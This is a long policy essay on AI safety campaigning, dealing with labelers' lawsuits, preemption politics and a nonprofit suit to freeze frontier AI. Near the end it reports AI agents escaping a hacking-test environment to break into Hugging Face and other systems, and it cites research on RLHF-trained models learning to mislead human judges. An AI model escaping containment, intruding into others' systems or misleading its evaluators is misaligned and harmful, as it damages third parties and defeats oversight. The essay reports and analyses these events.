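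Meta argued that it had no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected its jurisdiction argument and allowed the cases to proceed, but did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. According to TIME, a win for the workers could make technology companies, as well as their contractors, liable for what happens in subcontracted offices. Opponents reply that foreign firms would then move the jobs elsewhere.

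Two months after the ruling, the Senate majority leader introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim an employee brings "in relation to the contract of service". SOMO concludes that workers could still sue Sama but not Meta. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes the bill as a possible curb on exploitation, because contractors could no longer avoid responsibility by saying that someone else benefited from the work. Both readings fit the text, but President William Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that the workers' suits against Sama had "really bothered" him and that nobody would take the company to court again. Meta has denied asking for the bill.

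Workers challenged the bill in the High Court in September 2025, arguing that the Senate had passed it without proper public participation. A similar change was still before the National Assembly in July 2026, when the Assembly's majority leader described a clause that would redefine "employer" and "employee" for outsourcing firms. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that he presented it as a way to recognize remote workers.

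The threat to move jobs is real. SOMO cites an investigation that found Meta's moderation work had gone to Ghana. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing Meta's contract, which it had tried to keep. A foreign campaign for these workers has to consider that it might cause some of them to lose their income.

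Thirty former moderators are still suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, whose lawyers represent workers in the Kenyan cases, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

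### The American suits

American labelers mostly complain about wages. In December 2024 Steve McKinney sued Scale AI, which supplies labeled data to leading developers. He alleged that Scale had advertised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny payment, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). He also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when a task ran over the company's time estimate.

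The legal question is whether Scale's workers were independent contractors. California law presumes that a worker is an employee, who is entitled to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks, unless the company can prove that it doesn't control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent trade. Scale would have struggled to prove the second, since it sells labelled data. It agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability, and a San Francisco judge has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The settlement covers people who did the work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026.

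In June 2025 Meta had bought a stake in Scale for about $14 billion, more than a thousand times the settlement. Alexandr Wang, who was Scale's chief executive when McKinney sued and was one of the defendants, now leads Meta's work on AI. A payment that small will not affect how any developer trains its models.

The law firm Clarkson also sued Surge AI in May 2025 with similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) names Meta and OpenAI among Surge's clients, but the suit is against Surge. Mercor has asked a judge to send its case to arbitration (Morse, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, 2026). Arbitration is private and usually deals with one worker at a time, so it would not produce a public ruling or the internal documents that have helped the families and the authors.

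The workers in *Schuster v. Scale AI* allege that they developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder from having to hold conversations with AI models, sometimes for hours, about suicide, child sexual assault and violence. They also claim "moral injury", which Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content* describes as the harm people can suffer when they act against deeply held values. Their claim fits a campaign about AI better than the Kenyan moderators' does, because they say they were hurt while training chatbots, whereas the Kenyans were hurt by what people posted on Facebook.

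Whether a client is liable for injuries to a contractor's workers depends largely on how much control the client has. Two American moderators who watched TikTok videos for outside firms sued its owner, ByteDance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023) calls TikTok's control the primary question. ByteDance argued that nothing had stopped the moderators' own employers from protecting them. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the moderators' unfair-competition claim but let the injury claim proceed, Courthouse News reported.

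The group's main weakness on test 2, which asks whether an AI company's decision is to blame, is that OpenAI can say it paid $12.50 an hour and Sama decided how much of it reached the workers. A campaign can fairly answer that OpenAI chose the contractor and could have made a decent wage a condition of the contract, but that takes longer to explain than the Raines' allegation that OpenAI let Adam's conversations continue.

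### Who speaks for the workers

The Kenyan workers may do better on test 3, a group that is organised and willing to speak, than any other claimants except writers and artists. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators who worked on Meta's, ByteDance's and OpenAI's products formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. The president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association was among those who opposed the outsourcing bill in 2025, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). American labelers, by contrast, work alone at home for firms that can cut them off, and have mostly turned to lawyers.

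These organisations campaign for pay, trauma treatment, secure contracts and the right to sue. In May 2024, 97 Kenyan workers wrote an open letter to President Joe Biden that compared their conditions to modern slavery and described viewing murder and rape for less than $2 an hour. They wanted American technology companies to stop exploiting African workers.

Researchers who support the workers have been hostile to talk of extinction. Adrienne Williams, a former Amazon driver who became a labour organiser, wrote an essay for *Noema* in 2022 with the researchers Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru. It opened with the doomsday in *The Terminator* and contrasted such stories with the millions of underpaid people behind real AI systems. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments in March 2023, Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical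 risks and ignored actual harms, and they listed the exploitation of workers first.

Labelers may disagree with their allies, so a campaigner should ask the union and the association directly for their views. But the allies' criticism would be hard to answer if a campaign used a Kenyan moderator's illness to raise money for work on superintelligence and sent none of it to Kenya.

### Whether bad conditions make models less safe

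Labelers could pass test 5, which asks whether a harm shares a cause with catastrophe risk, in a way that no other claimants can. Developers use labelers' ratings to teach models to be honest and refuse dangerous requests. If low pay and tight deadlines leave labelers too rushed or exhausted to rate carefully, a developer may train a model that looks safe but isn't. The conditions that harm labelers would then also raise catastrophe risk.

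The best evidence for this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to hard questions. Training the model on human approval did not make it more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The researchers did not compare hurried judges with unhurried ones, so the time limit may not be why people were fooled. Still, docking pay when tasks ran long, as McKinney alleges Scale did, would discourage workers from checking an answer twice.

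Workers in a hurry may also use a chatbot to do the job. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 percent of the online workers they had hired to summarise medical abstracts did so. Their sample was only 44 people, and the task did not involve safety. But a developer that pays for human judgment and gets another model's output loses the human check.

The evidence on pay is less helpful to the argument. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that online workers who were paid more to sort pictures and solve word puzzles did more work but did it no better. Rating a chatbot's advice on chemistry takes more judgment than sorting pictures, so the finding may not apply. Developers have also begun to rely less on human raters. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model rates the harmfulness of answers against a written list of principles, and people rate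 only helpfulness. The more developers do this, the less labelers' conditions matter to the safety of the resulting models, and the fewer labelers developers need.

A university could test fairly cheaply whether rushing labelers makes models less safe. It could pay one group of labelers by the hour and another by the task with a strict time limit, train two copies of an open model on their ratings, and count how often each copy gave dangerous help. If the model trained on hurried ratings did clearly worse, labelers would have a safety argument that regulators in any country could use. Until someone produces such a result, campaigners should describe the connection as only plausible.

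Campaigners against AI catastrophe want developers to test models more thoroughly for dangerous behaviour, and people do much of that testing. Unless the campaigners also ask for limits on workers' exposure to disturbing material and for proper psychological care, they are asking for more of the work that the *Schuster* plaintiffs say made them ill.

### What the workers' demands would change

Most of the demands score low on test 6, remedy overlap. Back pay, counselling and employee status would help the workers a great deal but would hardly reduce the danger from advanced models. Making clients liable for their contractors would reduce it slightly, because a developer could not escape responsibility for careless testing by hiring another firm to do it.

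Protection for labelers who report what they see would be a more useful demand. Someone who spends the day trying to make an unreleased model misbehave may notice a dangerous ability before any regulator does. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a freelancer working through Scale or Mercor. Extending it to contractors would give labelers more power over their employers and give the state another source of warnings. A safety group could propose this to a labelers' union without either side giving up anything it cares about.

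Tests 1 and 4 give different results. The Kenyan moderators are strong on test 1 (identifiable people already harmed) because they have named plaintiffs and medical assessments, but voters in the countries that regulate OpenAI and Meta will rarely meet one, and American legislators aren't accountable to them. American labelers are constituents, but a dispute over a freelance job advertised at $25 to $40 an hour is unlikely to prompt street protests. The *Schuster* plaintiffs come closest to being both seriously injured and constituents.

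The claim should last for some years (test 7). Facebook paid $52 million in 2020 to settle with American moderators, and Motaung sued two years later. When Meta moved its moderation to Ghana, it created the conditions for new complaints there. But each wage settlement resolves the claims of the workers it covers, and if models take over most of the rating, fewer people will have new grievances just as the models become more dangerous.

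## How a campaign for present victims can displace catastrophe risk

A labeler who accepts a wage settlement may have no further reason to help a campaign on catastrophe, though the models she helped train keep improving. Diversion can also happen on a much larger scale, when a narrow law satisfies the public, a settlement silences the claimants, legislators trade one protection for another, or a broad coalition drops its least popular demand.

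### A narrow law satisfies the public

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the radio operator died that September. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. Campaigners against nuclear weapons now had identifiable victims and governments to blame, and in 1961 tens of thousands of American women marched in protest. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

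The treaty still allowed underground tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had backed it only after President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads that year to about 40,000 in 1986. Meanwhile, Americans worried less about nuclear war. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), cites surveys in which 64 percent named it as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did by the mid-1960s. He gives several reasons, including the Vietnam War, which drew away many activists, so the treaty can't explain the whole decline.

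Strontium-90 levels in milk and teeth fell, as the parents had asked. Their claim would easily have passed test 5, because the same weapons caused both the fallout and the danger of war. It would have done badly on test 6, because the remedy removed the pollution but left the weapons in place.

Some advocates of starting with present harms prefer a British precedent. Molly Russell was 14 when she killed herself in November 2017, after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and other sites. Her father Ian spoke publicly about her death in 2019, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to it. The Online Safety Act followed in 2023 and also covers fraud, terrorism, child abuse and much else. These advocates argue that one family's loss led to a law far wider than the harm that prompted it.

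The dates weaken that account, because the government published its first plans for internet safety in October 2017, a month before Molly died. Her case probably made it harder for ministers to abandon or shrink a broad plan that officials had already begun. A bereaved family could do the same for a broad AI bill, but only once someone had drafted it.

The two precedents differ most in what happened after they were adopted. The treaty named the places where governments could not test, and no institution had the power to add to them. The Online Safety Act put a regulator, Ofcom, in charge of continuing duties and let ministers add new offences, and the government was still tightening it in 2026. After the treaty, fallout faded, and so did the most personal reason to protest, but after the Act, children still found dangerous material online and Ian Russell still said that the law was too weak.

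Even so, the British law expanded only to cover more harms to people who use online services. It doesn't address models that could help someone make a pathogen. The Russell case is good evidence that a narrow grievance can support a broad law on the same subject, but much weaker evidence that it can support a law on a different subject.

California's Adam's Law could either help or displace work on catastrophe risk. Governor Newsom signed it as SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It requires companion chatbot companies to maintain crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside audits of child safety. A day earlier he had signed two laws that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. If the same firms ended up checking chatbots for children's safety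 and advanced models for dangerous abilities, Adam's Law would help pay for a profession that catastrophe campaigners need. If the audits stay separate, the law may make chatbots safer for children while leaving catastrophe risk in place, roughly as the treaty made milk safer without removing the larger danger.

Before such a bill passes, a campaign should worry if the people running the dangerous activity support the bill because they can carry on as before, as the Joint Chiefs could. It should also worry if the text lists forbidden features but gives nobody the power to add to the list. After the bill is signed, the campaign can count how many of its supporters respond to the next appeal.

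### A settlement silences the claimants

In 1933 the board of Johns-Manville, a large American asbestos company, agreed to settle the claims of eleven sick workers on condition that their lawyer take no part in new cases against it. This excluded one of the few people who knew both the evidence and the victims. Asbestos workers did not win a major case against manufacturers until 1973. The lawyer's promise accounts for only part of that delay, because other lawyers could have sued and compensation laws stopped many workers from suing their employers.

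Nobody has shown that an AI company has obtained a promise like that. The terms on which Character.AI and Google settled with Megan Garcia and other families are secret, so outsiders can't tell what the families are still allowed to say. A settlement can also keep evidence from the public without silencing anyone. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), four states took Meta to trial on 18 August over harm to children, and eight days later 52 attorneys general announced a settlement. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, restrict teenagers' use of its platforms and accept an independent auditor.

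The attorneys general got far more than the Johns-Manville workers did, and they remain free to criticise Meta. But the jury never decided whether the company had harmed children, and the public lost the weeks of testimony a full trial would have brought. Testimony may matter more than money to a campaign on catastrophe. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing into a week helps such a campaign only if a court makes the company's internal records public.

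The Meta settlement doesn't seem to have made the states less willing to sue, since eight of them sued OpenAI seven weeks later. Private claimants are more vulnerable, because a family has only one case and a company can make silence a condition of settling. Campaigners should be wary when a settlement offer arrives shortly before executives have to testify, when it binds the lawyers as well as the clients, or when families who used to attend hearings stop coming. They can't fairly ask a family to refuse a settlement, but they can avoid relying on a single family and can cite documents already in the public record.

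### Legislators trade one protection for another

A trade is most likely over preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. Congress has passed no law on catastrophe risk, so the main legal protections against it in the United States are state laws such as California's SB 53.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht credits popular opposition that reached senators through Steve Bannon, the populist broadcaster, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Supporters of preemption seem to have learned from the defeat. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. That exemption addressed the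 most popular objection to preemption but did not protect SB 53.

The White House published its AI plan on 20 March 2026. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* (2026) points out that five of the plan's seven pillars ask for new federal action, on subjects including child safety and AI-enabled fraud, so it was more than deregulation. But Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* reports that the plan paired preemption with child safety and left out loss of control and biological risk. The plan therefore offered something to people who cared only about children.

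Utah's HB 286 covered both catastrophe risk and child safety, but the White House still declared itself "categorically opposed" to it. The bill mostly copied SB 53 and, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, also required developers to publish child protection plans. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, told Transformer for *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* that the White House's opposition had turned something negotiable into something existential. His polling found that Trump voters overwhelmingly favoured child-safety rules for AI.

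Two federal offers followed in June, and catastrophe campaigners would have had to give up more under one than the other. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft on 4 June that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In return, auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Because the freeze covers development, it would affect SB 53 more directly than it would affect a law on chatbots already in use. But SB 53 doesn't require audits, so a campaigner could reasonably have preferred the federal version if the audits were rigorous. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the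 dangers of advanced AI.

The other offer was a plainer case of diversion. The White House proposed to block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for passing federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies. Parents, performers and some targets of deepfakes would have gained, but none of the three measures deals with catastrophe. According to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Senator Marsha Blackburn was finalising the text. A year earlier she had helped to defeat a moratorium on state AI regulation. She may have changed her mind for good reasons, since she had worked for years to protect children online and this was a chance to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. But a legislator who opposes preemption for the sake of one group can accept it once that group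 gets a good enough law.

The bargain also had critics on the right. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, Loesel (2026) described it as trading free expression online for free markets, because the child-safety and likeness rules would restrict speech.

By September the Senate's own talks were about catastrophe. John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws.

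Cruz had already cancelled a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, that was planned for before the August recess. He said he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation. This is the clearest recent example of a politician citing present victims as the reason for a delay on AI, but child safety may have been an excuse. By late September he was blaming the lack of bipartisan agreement, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and he and Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election. The negotiators had also been arguing over who should run the safety tests, an issue unrelated to child safety.

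Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, and Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans for preemption. ABC News had reported in June that states were still passing AI laws (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can override them, though, and even a Democratic majority could accept preemption in exchange for a generous enough offer to parents or workers.

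The earliest sign that catastrophe laws are being traded for protections for present victims is a preemption bill's list of exemptions. If the bill exempts child-safety laws but not laws like SB 53, its drafters have chosen to satisfy child-safety advocates and ignore people worried about catastrophe. Another sign is a single package that combines the claimants' favourite bill with a freeze on state laws. Before such a package appears, a safety group should ask its allies whether they would support a bill that protected children and cancelled SB 53. An ally who hesitates might accept that trade.

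### A coalition drops its least popular demand

In 2026 three advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Demand Progress and Public Citizen, organised a petition asking the House Democrats' AI commission to oppose preemption. It drew more than 25,000 signatures, over 3,000 from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs. In ARI's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, leaders of the three groups talk about children, jobs, electricity bills and the military's choice of targets. None of them mentions extinction or loss of control, although ARI has worried that xAI's lawsuit could destroy SB 53.

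The omission did no harm that time because the petitioners wanted Congress to leave all state laws alone, which would have protected SB 53 along with the chatbot laws. The omission would matter if Democrats offered to exempt child-safety laws and let Congress override the rest. Many people who had signed for their children's sake would then have what they wanted, and nobody could cite the 25,000 signatures as support for SB 53.

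Leicht expects any broad movement on AI safety to lose its focus on catastrophe. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that loss of control is too complicated an issue to attract enough members, so organisers would have to recruit people through concerns about jobs or the environment, or dislike of technology companies. Because safety has no lasting demand or visible measure of success, the leaders would struggle to tell members what to do next. An easier cause would then take over, and the movement would become an "everything bagel of populist commitments". He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around a single goal.

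In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht takes the argument further, claiming that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its fate depends more on the public mood than on the merits of any policy. The campaign against the moratorium brought together Nashville artists and people who fear extinction, and they won because they only had to agree on what to oppose. They had little in common once the question became what Congress should do. He thinks Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, for example, backed a pause on AI because it suited their case against corporations, and that their bill was too imprecise to make anyone safer.

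Leicht recommends organising present victims in small groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as workers or artists, and praises Encode for combining youth advocacy with legislation on child abuse images. He opposes merging such groups into a movement for AI safety. Separate groups never made the extinction demand, so they can't drop it, and their mistakes do less damage to safety organisations.

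Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, replied to Leicht in an interview with Transformer, calling his position "emblematic of the sort of anti-politics" of the AI safety community. He argued that Congress will legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates like the timing, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. However persuasive their argument about extinction, he said, safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they join constituencies that have power of their own. If the community refuses, "its concerns will be left out".

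McCoy has a fair point about money. Leading the Future, a pro-industry network of political action committees, has reported raising more than $75 million. He is less convincing on whether extinction can reach the agenda by itself. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that ControlAI, which leads with extinction, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign. Alfour says that the people who had advised the group to concentrate on current issues "were wrong". The September 2026 debate that put loss of control at the centre of American politics began with a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems, not with bereaved parents or unions.

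But reaching the agenda did not produce a law. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau and colleagues report. In Britain, 112 sympathetic lawmakers had not produced a binding law either. That supports McCoy's view that good arguments need voters behind them. Leicht can answer that the quiet negotiations he recommends had no fair test either, since Cruz and Klobuchar were talking during an election campaign and a national alarm. The dispute therefore depends on whether allies would still ask for catastrophe measures when a bill was close to passing, and no bill has come that close yet.

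The November elections gave politicians an easy way to avoid the question of catastrophe risk. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the result combines the two subjects, a legislator could respond with rules on data centers' water and electricity use and claim to have honoured it. Incoming committee chairs have promised investigations into a broader range of subjects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight of AI companies among them, alongside data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk.

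One way to guard against this is to choose members by what they ask for instead of why they joined. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A parent who joins has therefore accepted its proposed pause. This rule limits the group's size, since many people worried about chatbots will not accept a pause. In the same article, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said that climate groups can disagree about a great deal because they all want to slow warming, and wondered whether AI groups could ever settle on a goal like that.

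When a coalition is about to drop its demand on catastrophe risk, its documents usually show it first. Catastrophe appears in the founding statement but not the petition, or in the petition but not the draft bill. The time to check is when the coalition moves from opposing a law to writing one. A safety group could insist on one specific clause, such as independent tests for weapons-related abilities, and decide in advance to leave if its partners remove it.

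### The opposite complaint

Some critics think concern about catastrophe already diverts attention and money from present victims, and they can point to spending. AlgorithmWatch cites OpenAI's grants for work on aligning superhuman systems and the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. The Brookings Institution has argued that the dominant discussion of AI safety favours abstract future scenarios over harms to marginalised communities.

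Donors do fund alignment work, but this diverts money from present victims only if those donors would otherwise have paid for work on bias, wages or deepfakes. Open Philanthropy also gives heavily to global health and farm animal welfare, so money not spent on alignment might have gone to malaria nets. The complaint about diversion is harder to dismiss where safety groups and victims' groups seek the same hearing or the same official's time.

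In 2023 Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI policy, tried to check the complaint that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. He looked at new policies, online searches, the social media followings of people who work on AI ethics, the fundraising of organisations that deal with current harms, and parallels with environmentalism. He found some reason to doubt the complaint but considered none of the evidence conclusive. Interest in every aspect of AI was rising at the time, which could have hidden a loss of attention to present harms. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which found no consistent distraction among readers, avoid that problem but don't measure money or legislators' time.

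In September 2026, while loss of control over AI dominated the national debate, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, seven on data centers, and the No Robo Bosses Act, which stops employers from leaving firing and discipline to AI alone. He also vetoed several bills that unions wanted, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers with AI. Nothing suggests that fear of extinction caused the vetoes, and the legislature had worked on these bills for months, so it was unlikely to abandon them over one month's news.

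The Senate draft could give the critics a much better example. It would give the federal government strong powers against catastrophe and override state AI laws, but as of September nobody had published the text showing which laws. If the override covered chatbots, a safety group that endorsed the bill would be giving up Adam's Law to get it.

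## Joining present claimants to a catastrophe claim

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, went to court to prevent a catastrophe. With the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had that day, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from directing research into better ones.

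### A lawsuit without a victim

The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that breaks almost any other law counts as unlawful, and a judge can order the company to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits object to: recursive self-improvement, the development of AI that matches or surpasses humans, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits call this conduct a public nuisance, as Florida does in its suit. In California a nuisance can be a danger to health or an interference with property, and the nonprofits allege both, since AI agents have already broken into computer systems.

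Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from AI companies. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that an AI catastrophe might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. That warning supports asking for an injunction, since no company could pay damages on that scale.

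Since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say the threat forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They don't say that AI has hurt anyone they represent. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about diverted resources in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent some 200 hours dealing with one of the insurer's policies. The US Supreme Court was stricter in 2024, when it held that anti-abortion medical groups could not gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a drug. That ruling doesn't bind state courts, which may be why the nonprofits sued in one.

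In effect, groups that work largely on present harms are telling a judge that the danger of catastrophe has taken time and money from their other work. Critics of the safety movement have complained of this for years. Public Citizen's leaders did not mention extinction when they petitioned against preemption, but their lawsuit does. This may be a sign that concern about present harms led them to worry about catastrophe, though news of escaped AI agents could have persuaded them on its own.

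Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. No company had filed an answer by the following day, and no hearing or ruling had been reported by early December. The best clue to the defence is OpenAI's reply to Florida, which in September asked the judge in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman then said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Suing five companies partly meets that objection, though developers in China could carry on.

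The companies have other good arguments. A judge would have to decide what "more capable" means for systems that improve at some tasks and not at others. If the benchmark includes models that a company has built but not released, the company could still release them. California judges may also decline an unfair competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

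In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for this particular order is much harder to make. He objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of AI as though it meant nobody could control it. Nobody can fully predict how an aircraft or a medicine will behave either, but people use both because they can assess and limit the risks. The comparison also supports the nonprofits, because a regulator must approve an aircraft or a medicine before anyone can sell it, and American law requires no such approval for an AI model.

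The suit could be useful even if the judge never orders a halt. If it survives the companies' first motion to dismiss, the nonprofits can demand internal records on safety testing.

### What a parent or a hacked firm would add

One of the nonprofits' lawyers, former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, already has a client who says a chatbot harmed her. In March 2026 he sued OpenAI and Microsoft on behalf of Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania. She alleges that ChatGPT's flattery fed delusions that ended in a psychotic break on a family holiday (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). She wants damages, a refund of her subscription, and stronger protections and warnings.

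Chesterton could have given the nonprofits several things they lack. Her subscription fees are an obvious financial loss. She can put her negligence claims to a jury, whereas a judge alone decides an unfair competition claim. She also has a personal story, though a bereaved parent's would be more powerful.

But the order the nonprofits want would do little for either woman or parent, because it would freeze AI at its November 2026 level and leave every existing chatbot on sale. Parents whose child died after talking to GPT-4o would gain nothing, since OpenAI has already retired that model. The companies' lawyers would also spend months on the child's medical history, turning a case about controlling future systems into an argument over the cause of one death. Platkin's decision to keep Chesterton's case separate looks sensible.

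A hacked firm would fit the nonprofits' claim much better. It would lose money investigating and repairing the break-in, and the break-in itself would interfere with its property. The firm would not have to prove what drove a troubled person to act. The judge would still have to accept that more capable systems would make such attacks worse, but the firm would have suffered a small version of the harm the order aims to prevent.

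Some present claimants want the opposite remedy. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit by AI users in Florida and California who accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the allegation that this could harm paying subscribers. Remedy overlap is negative here, because winning would make it harder for companies to slow down. An order from the San Francisco court would probably protect the companies from such claims, since rivals who stop on a judge's order have not made a deal with each other.

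An earlier plaintiff sued OpenAI alone, over risks to Hawaii, and asked for much less. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff wanted the company to restore its pledge of 20 percent of resources to safety research and follow a safety framework it had published. A judge may find it easier to hold a company to its own promises than to design a halt. The states now suing OpenAI also cite its research pledge, so a victim who relied on the company's assurances could perhaps make the same demand.

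### People harmed by events like the one campaigners fear

A campaign could also turn to people and organisations harmed by events that resemble the feared catastrophe. These include the owners of computer systems that AI agents broke into and people attacked by users a company had already identified as dangerous.

The best-known break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the platform. The nonprofits allege that OpenAI took days to notice. OpenAI acknowledged the incident, and Hugging Face published its own findings. According to the nonprofits, OpenAI's agents also tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health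 database.

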